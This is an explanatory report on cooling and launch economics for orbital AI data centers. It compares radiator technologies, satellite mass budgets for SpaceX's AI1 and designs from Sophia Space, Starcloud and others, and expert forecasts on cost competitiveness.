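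A tile would struggle with a Rubin GPU. The chip needs 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts at full speed, the output of five or six of Sophia's 400-watt tiles, and its heat would have to spread back out over several square meters. The drop in temperature along the way can be estimated by treating the tile as a round aluminum plate with the chip in the middle:

ΔT ≈ Q ÷ (2πkt) × (ln(R ÷ r) − ½)

Q is the chip's heat, k is the metal's thermal conductivity (about 200 watts per meter per degree for aluminum), t is the plate's thickness, and R and r are the radii of the plate and the chip. A 60-watt Jetson five centimeters in radius, cooled by a quarter of a tile, would run about six degrees hotter than the edge of the plate, even if the full centimeter were solid aluminum. A two-kilowatt GPU would need 4.3 square meters of plate and run more than 400 degrees hotter than the edge.

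Heat pipes or vapor chambers would spread the heat far better than solid metal, which is why the integrated-panel design described earlier uses them. They are still passive, so Sophia could adopt them in a later tile. Sophia's software moves work between processors so that no part gets too hot. The current tile suits many small jobs, such as analyzing images for a nearby satellite. Customers can attach it to their own spacecraft or fly it alongside, connected by laser.

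Tiles also need some protection from cold. Aerospace America's *No fans needed* reports that the solar cells provide modest heating in addition to the heat from computing. Reim's *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat* reports that Sophia plans to test the tile in 2027 on a Nova, a standard satellite model made by Apex. Payload gives late 2027 or early 2028 for the first flight of a complete tile.

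### Which designs could carry Vera Rubin hardware?

| Design | Power | Cooling | Moving parts in the cooling | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler relay satellite | up to 240 W for computing | Probably conduction to the satellite's skin | None | In service |
| Sophia TILE | about 250–400 W per tile | Heat spreader and dark side of the tile | None | First flight planned for 2027 or early 2028 |
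| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW | Pumped liquid, unfolding radiator | Pumps, hinges | Booked for 2027 |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | Probably as on Starcloud-2 | Probably pumps, hinges | Production lines under construction |
| Cowboy Space satellite | 1 MW | Radiators, details unpublished | Unpublished | First rocket planned for late 2028 |
| Starcloud-4 | 5 GW | Liquid-cooled modules, very large radiators | Pumps, valves, probably hinges | Concept |

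Starcloud-2 has barely enough power to run a Space-1 module near full speed, and it should fly before the module is ready. Payload reports that Starcloud hopes to launch Space-1 in late 2028. Starcloud-3 could carry either a few of the modules or a complete 72-GPU system. Cowboy's satellite could carry several such systems, but its radiator is the least documented among those of the large designs. Kepler's current satellites and Sophia's tiles are too small for any of this hardware.

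In August, Starcloud's press release *Starcloud Raises $250 Million at $2.3 Billion Valuation* (2026), edited by StorageNewsletter, still described Space-1 as a joint effort with Nvidia. Muon Space, a satellite maker that Nvidia added to its list after March, is designing its Condor-Ultra satellite to carry the module. The first flight is due in 2028, according to ISS Tracker's *Muon Space unveils Starship-class satellite platform for orbital data centers*.

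If Nvidia has dropped the Space-1 name, these companies could use the smaller, four-GPU class of Kyber Galaxy. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that Kyber Galaxy could go into AI spacecraft other than SpaceX's. The satellite's builder would still have to provide a radiator of about 9 to 14 square meters to cool the four-GPU system at full power. That is much closer to what satellites already carry than the 245 square meters needed for a full rack.

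## Does cooling make computing in orbit too heavy or too expensive?

Cooling would make a satellite like SpaceX's AI1 too heavy if its radiators resembled the space station's. At AI1's average load of 120 kilowatts, such cooling hardware would weigh about 9.2 metric tons, more than four times what SpaceX's figures imply for the whole satellite. Carbon-fiber panels that run warmer could remove the same heat and weigh only 330 to 710 kilograms. If such panels work and SpaceX can build them cheaply, cooling becomes a small part of the cost, and launch prices matter far more.

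### From square meters to kilograms

Specific heat rejection is the heat shed per kilogram of cooling hardware. For a flat radiator, it equals the heat a square meter of panel sheds divided by its mass, including its share of pipes and pumps.

Forethought estimates that radiators of the station's era shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram and that the panels it proposes would shed roughly 170 to 360. The low end of that range is for a carbon-fiber panel 1.5 millimeters thick that weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter, or 3.6 with plumbing. At 20 °C it sheds 633 watts per square meter, which is about 175 watts per kilogram (633 ÷ 3.6). The high end is for a lighter honeycomb panel at 40 °C.

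Nobody has flown such panels at the size a data center needs. The nearest hardware is a set of carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and tested on the ground. Forethought estimates that they would reach about 90 watts per kilogram as a complete system. Turyshev allows 12.5 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt of computing, and that radiator must also reject 250 watts of other heat, so it rejects 100 watts per kilogram. This is below Forethought's range even though the radiator runs at 77 °C, because the radiator absorbs more heat from its surroundings and its weight includes protection against punctures.

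| Cooling hardware | Specific heat rejection | Mass for 120 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Space-station era | 13 W/kg | 9,200 kg |
| NASA carbon composite, tested on the ground | about 90 W/kg | 1,300 kg |
| Turyshev's design | 100 W/kg | 1,200 kg |
| Proposed carbon panels at 20 °C | about 170 W/kg | 710 kg |
| Proposed carbon panels at 40 °C | about 360 W/kg | 330 kg |

Most of the improvement over the station comes from running the panels warmer and keeping them out of the Sun. The station's main radiators weigh about 14 kilograms per square meter and are rated at 147 watts per square meter. AI1's 110 square meters of panel would have to shed 1,091 watts per square meter at the average load, 7.4 times as much. Even if those panels weighed 6.6 kilograms per square meter, like a traditional satellite radiator, they would reach 165 watts per kilogram before counting pumps and pipes. A satellite can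 therefore get close to Forethought's lower figure without carbon fiber, provided its chips tolerate warm coolant.

The step from 13 to 170 watts per kilogram is a little over one order of magnitude, and temperature accounts for much of it. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) therefore overstates the cooling problem when it argues that orbital AI needs heat and communications systems "orders of magnitude beyond anything that exists today".

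Critics of Forethought's study found two errors in its radiator formula. The formula assumes that white paint reflects Earth's infrared as well as it reflects sunlight, and it counts the heat from Earth on only one side of the panel. Correcting both errors lowers the estimate from 633 to 522 watts per square meter, and the range to about 145 to 315 watts per kilogram. But the study also assumes that one side of the panel directly faces the Sun. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun removes that heat and raises the estimate to about 645 watts per square meter, so the original estimate holds for a satellite oriented this way.

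### Does the radiator fit into AI1's mass?

At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, AI1 would weigh about 2.1 tons if the figure refers to peak load, or 1.7 tons if it refers to average load. In October 2025, Musk spoke of a more ambitious 100 kilowatts per ton, as quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026).

SpaceX hasn't published a mass breakdown, but Forethought estimates that the solar array on a Starlink V3 satellite weighs about 2.2 kilograms per square meter, and that a stripped-down array could weigh 1.2.

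| Part of AI1 | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber Galaxy computer | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Solar array, 600 m² | 710 kg | 1,290 kg |
| Radiator, 110 m² | 260 kg | 730 kg |
| Total | 1,470 kg | 2,520 kg |

The light version uses the honeycomb carbon panels and leaves about 670 kilograms for the frame, thrusters, battery, lasers and everything else. The heavy version uses traditional radiator panels and is too heavy even without those parts. Replacing its radiator with the 1.5-millimeter carbon panels would save 330 kilograms, but the total would still be slightly above 2.1 tons.

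The solar array is the heaviest item in both versions, so SpaceX needs a lighter array at least as much as a lighter radiator. TechSpot reports that Nvidia has cut the computer to a third of the ground rack's weight. That saves about a ton, which is more than the radiator weighs in either version.

Independent estimates for whole satellites are much higher than SpaceX's. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or 4.1 to 7.1 tons for a 120-kilowatt satellite. Forethought's radiators make up 13% of the satellite's mass in its conservative scenario and 8% in its middle one, which implies 44 and 35 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite. At 120 kilowatts, that is 5.3 and 4.2 tons, at least twice as much as AI1. SpaceX may have found ways to save weight, but its figure is for a draft design, and spacecraft usually gain weight as engineers finish them.

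### What would the launch cost?

Turyshev uses a list price of about $3,360 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch, while Forethought puts the present cost of reaching orbit at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Brown (2026) warns in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* that such figures measure different things. For example, a list price includes SpaceX's profit, which SpaceX doesn't pay when it launches its own satellites.

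Forethought also estimates that Starship flights would cost SpaceX about $475 per kilogram if it throws away the whole rocket each time, $228 if each booster flies ten times, and $93 if each upper stage does too. If both stages fly 25 times, the cost falls to about $51.

The table gives the cost of launching just the cooling hardware for 120 kilowatts:

| Launch price per kg | Station-era hardware | Carbon panels at 20 °C | Carbon panels at 40 °C |
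|---|---|---|---|
| $3,360 | $31 million | $2.4 million | $1.1 million |
| $1,500 | $14 million | $1.1 million | $500,000 |
| $250 | $2.3 million | $180,000 | $83,000 |
| $100 | $920,000 | $71,000 | $33,000 |

Forethought assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.1 million for 120 kilowatts. Launching station-era radiators at the Falcon 9 list price would cost ten times as much as the computer they cool, while launching carbon panels at $100 per kilogram would cost 1 to 2% as much.

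Cheap launches could also justify a larger radiator on SpaceX's AI1. AI1 needs coolant 12 degrees warmer than Nvidia's ground limit to shed 120 kilowatts. Another 20 square meters of panel would let it stay within that limit. At 3.6 kilograms per square meter, the extra panel would weigh 71 kilograms and cost about $18,000 to launch at $250 per kilogram. If the warmer coolant caused another 1% of the chips to fail, the loss would be about $31,000. At the Falcon 9 price, launching the same panel would cost $240,000, so running the chips hot might be cheaper.

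It may even make sense to cool the whole rack at full power. That would take about 135 square meters more radiator and 308 square meters more solar array than AI1 has. With the 1.5-millimeter carbon panels and a V3-type array, these would add about 1.2 tons, making the satellite a little over 50% heavier, not counting any extra structure. Its peak computing speed would rise by about 70%, though text generation would speed up by less.

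### Cooling's share of the total cost

Forethought estimates that heat-rejection hardware makes up 2 to 5% of the total cost of an orbital data center. In the conservative scenario, where launches cost $250 per kilogram and radiators run at 20 °C, the share is 4.5%, or about $2.2 billion per gigawatt over five years. In the middle scenario, where launches cost $100 per kilogram and radiators run at 40 °C, the share is roughly 2%, or about $0.7 billion per gigawatt over the same period.

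Those low shares depend on cheap manufacturing as well as cheap launches. The cooling budget allows at most about $250 to $380 per kilogram of radiator, and less if it also covers launch. Space hardware has traditionally cost many times that. If the carbon panels and their plumbing cost $2,000 per kilogram to build, the hardware for 120 kilowatts would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, roughly a quarter to half the price of the computer. SpaceX's experience mass-producing Starlink satellites should help, though less with liquid-filled panels than with solar panels.

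Cooling's share of the total cost also depends on the price of chips, which accounts for most of it. If chips cost more, cooling's share would fall even though cooling would cost the same.

In a worse case, where launches cost $250 per kilogram and radiators are no better than the 1990s design, Forethought puts the extra cost at more than $8 billion per gigawatt. But at 13 watts per kilogram, a gigawatt would need 77,000 tons of radiators, which would cost $19 billion to launch. Forethought's figure presumably assumes old-style panels running at 20 °C or more, where they would shed at least 2.5 times as much heat per kilogram. Either amount would make computing in orbit clearly more expensive than on the ground. Forethought's conservative satellites already cost $48.2 billion per gigawatt over five years, compared with $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion for data centers on the ground.

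Forethought also concludes that cooling could be cheaper in orbit than on Earth, where it estimates a cost of about $3 billion per gigawatt. Van Berkel gives $5 billion to $10 billion for the cooling systems of a one-gigawatt site on the ground, while one critic of Forethought's study put the figure nearer $0.7 billion. If the critic is right, cooling in orbit is no cheaper even in the middle scenario. Nvidia's acceptance of 45 °C coolant supports the critic's lower estimate, since many ground sites can now avoid the cost of chillers.

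### Gartner, Huang and Musk

Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks companies are wasting their money on orbital data centers. Briefly's *orbital datacenters are a pie in the sky idea* quotes his argument that the economics fail because of launch costs and the "immense technical challenges" of cooling in a vacuum. IBM reports that Gartner called the excitement "peak insanity" and expects no practical applications "for decades, if ever". According to heise online's *Peak insanity*, Ray makes an exception for data collected in space, such as satellite images, and thinks work on cooling could produce useful inventions.

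Ray also argues that the hardware must survive temperature swings between 100 and 400 kelvins (−173 to 127 °C) and needs parts, such as solar panels, that cost about 1,000 times as much as on Earth. Neither objection applies well to AI1. An edge-on radiator in a dawn-dusk orbit would stay well within that temperature range, even with the computer off. Forethought notes that Starlink uses ordinary silicon solar cells at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, compared with $50 to $100 for traditional space cells. Ray's price objection applies to satellites that use traditional cells.

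Huang was also doubtful about the near term. On an earnings call on 25 February 2026, less than three weeks before he announced the Space-1 module, an analyst asked him about data centers in space. He answered that "the economics are poor today, but it's going to improve over time", according to the transcript, Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said the radiators would have to be "fairly large" and ruled out liquid cooling because it is heavy and freezes. He also said that heat could leave only by conduction, though he evidently meant radiation.

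Nvidia has since changed its mind about liquid coolant, and Kyber Galaxy uses it. The coolant's weight is a minor problem. If AI1's panels had tubes four millimeters wide every five centimeters, they would hold about 28 kilograms of water mixture, roughly 1% of the satellite's implied mass. The risk of freezing is a stronger objection than weight, at least when a radiator is idle.

Musk's forecast is far more optimistic. In the October 2025 statement that van Berkel quotes, he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", or by late 2028 at the latest. He reasoned that a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing a year with no maintenance. This assumes a mass of only 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel uses the same ratio and a Starship price of $200 per kilogram to estimate that launching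 a gigawatt would cost $2 billion. At Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, it would cost $7 billion to $12 billion.

Van Berkel, who is otherwise skeptical about training large models in orbit, considers cooling a 100-kilowatt satellite plausible. The calculation behind that judgment is too optimistic because it assumes a radiator at 370 kelvins (97 °C), a temperature that Musk gave for GPUs, and ignores absorbed heat and the temperature drop between chip and radiator. GPUs start throttling well below 97 °C, and a cooler radiator needs more area. Even with these corrections, cooling a satellite of AI1's size is still plausible.

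Other analysts expect orbit to become competitive later than Musk does. In May 2026, Forethought said this could happen within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on track. Bain's *orbital data centers beyond the grid* estimates that a 100-megawatt constellation would cost about 50% more per kilowatt today than a similar site on the ground, mainly because of launch, and that orbit could start to outcompete the ground by the mid-2030s.

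### Would orbit be cheaper if cooling weighed nothing?

Turyshev's cost model helps separate heat from the other objections. It compares the cost of a satellite with that of a ground data center's buildings, power equipment and cooling, leaving out the chips because both need them. The ground infrastructure costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt can match that only if building and launching it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total.

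If the radiators weighed nothing, the satellite would weigh 27.5 kilograms per kilowatt, and the launch price limit would rise to between about $360 and $1,450 per kilogram. That is still far below the Falcon 9 list price of $3,360 per kilogram, even without counting the cost of building the satellite. Weightless radiators would therefore make the required launch price easier to reach, but they would not make orbit competitive at the Falcon 9 price.

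*Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a later, less favorable analysis by the same physicist, which found that orbital data centers would cost 19 to 29% more than those on Earth even with launches at $100 per kilogram. They would break even only if electricity on the ground cost around 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what data centers pay in states like Texas. Forethought finds orbit about 7% cheaper than a grid-connected site at the same launch price. The gap between the two results is several times cooling's share of the cost in Forethought's middle scenario, so disagreement about radiators alone is unlikely to explain it. Part of the gap may come from the low prices Forethought assumes for the rest of the satellite, which one critic put at about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today.

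The number of launches is a separate limit. Tomaswick reports that keeping one gigawatt of computing in orbit supplied with new computers would take 12,000 tons of cargo a year, or about 2.3 Starship flights a week. That is about 120 flights a year, most of the 145 that US regulators allowed Starship when Forethought wrote its study. Better radiators would barely reduce the number of flights, because the cargo is replacement computers.

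Chip supply limits data centers on the ground as well as in orbit, and Forethought expects it to become the tighter limit once Starship flies often. Orbit could then become less attractive, because an operator with a fixed number of chips would want them where it can replace the parts around them.

Orbit's clearest disadvantage is repair. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based on failures in a large cluster run by Meta, so about 38% would have failed after five years. A technician on the ground can put a new chip in the same slot, but in orbit the failed chip's share of the solar array, radiator and launch cost is wasted. To account for this, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. A ground operator can also keep using old chips for as long as they earn money, while chips on a satellite with a five-year life are lost when the satellite comes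 down.

Failed chips make cooling easier because they produce no heat. If AI1 lost 38% of its chips and the rest ran as before, its heat load would fall from 120 kilowatts to about 75. The radiator could then lose a third of its area to punctures and still keep the surviving chips cool, or SpaceX could run those chips faster.

Replacing only the computer would keep the radiators and solar array in use for longer. According to Tomaswick, this would cut the cargo mass by 43% compared with replacing the whole satellite, but it would cut the cost of each calculation by only 10% because new chips are expensive. A visiting robot would also have to disconnect and reconnect the coolant lines without spilling coolant, a job that went wrong for astronauts on the station in 2010.
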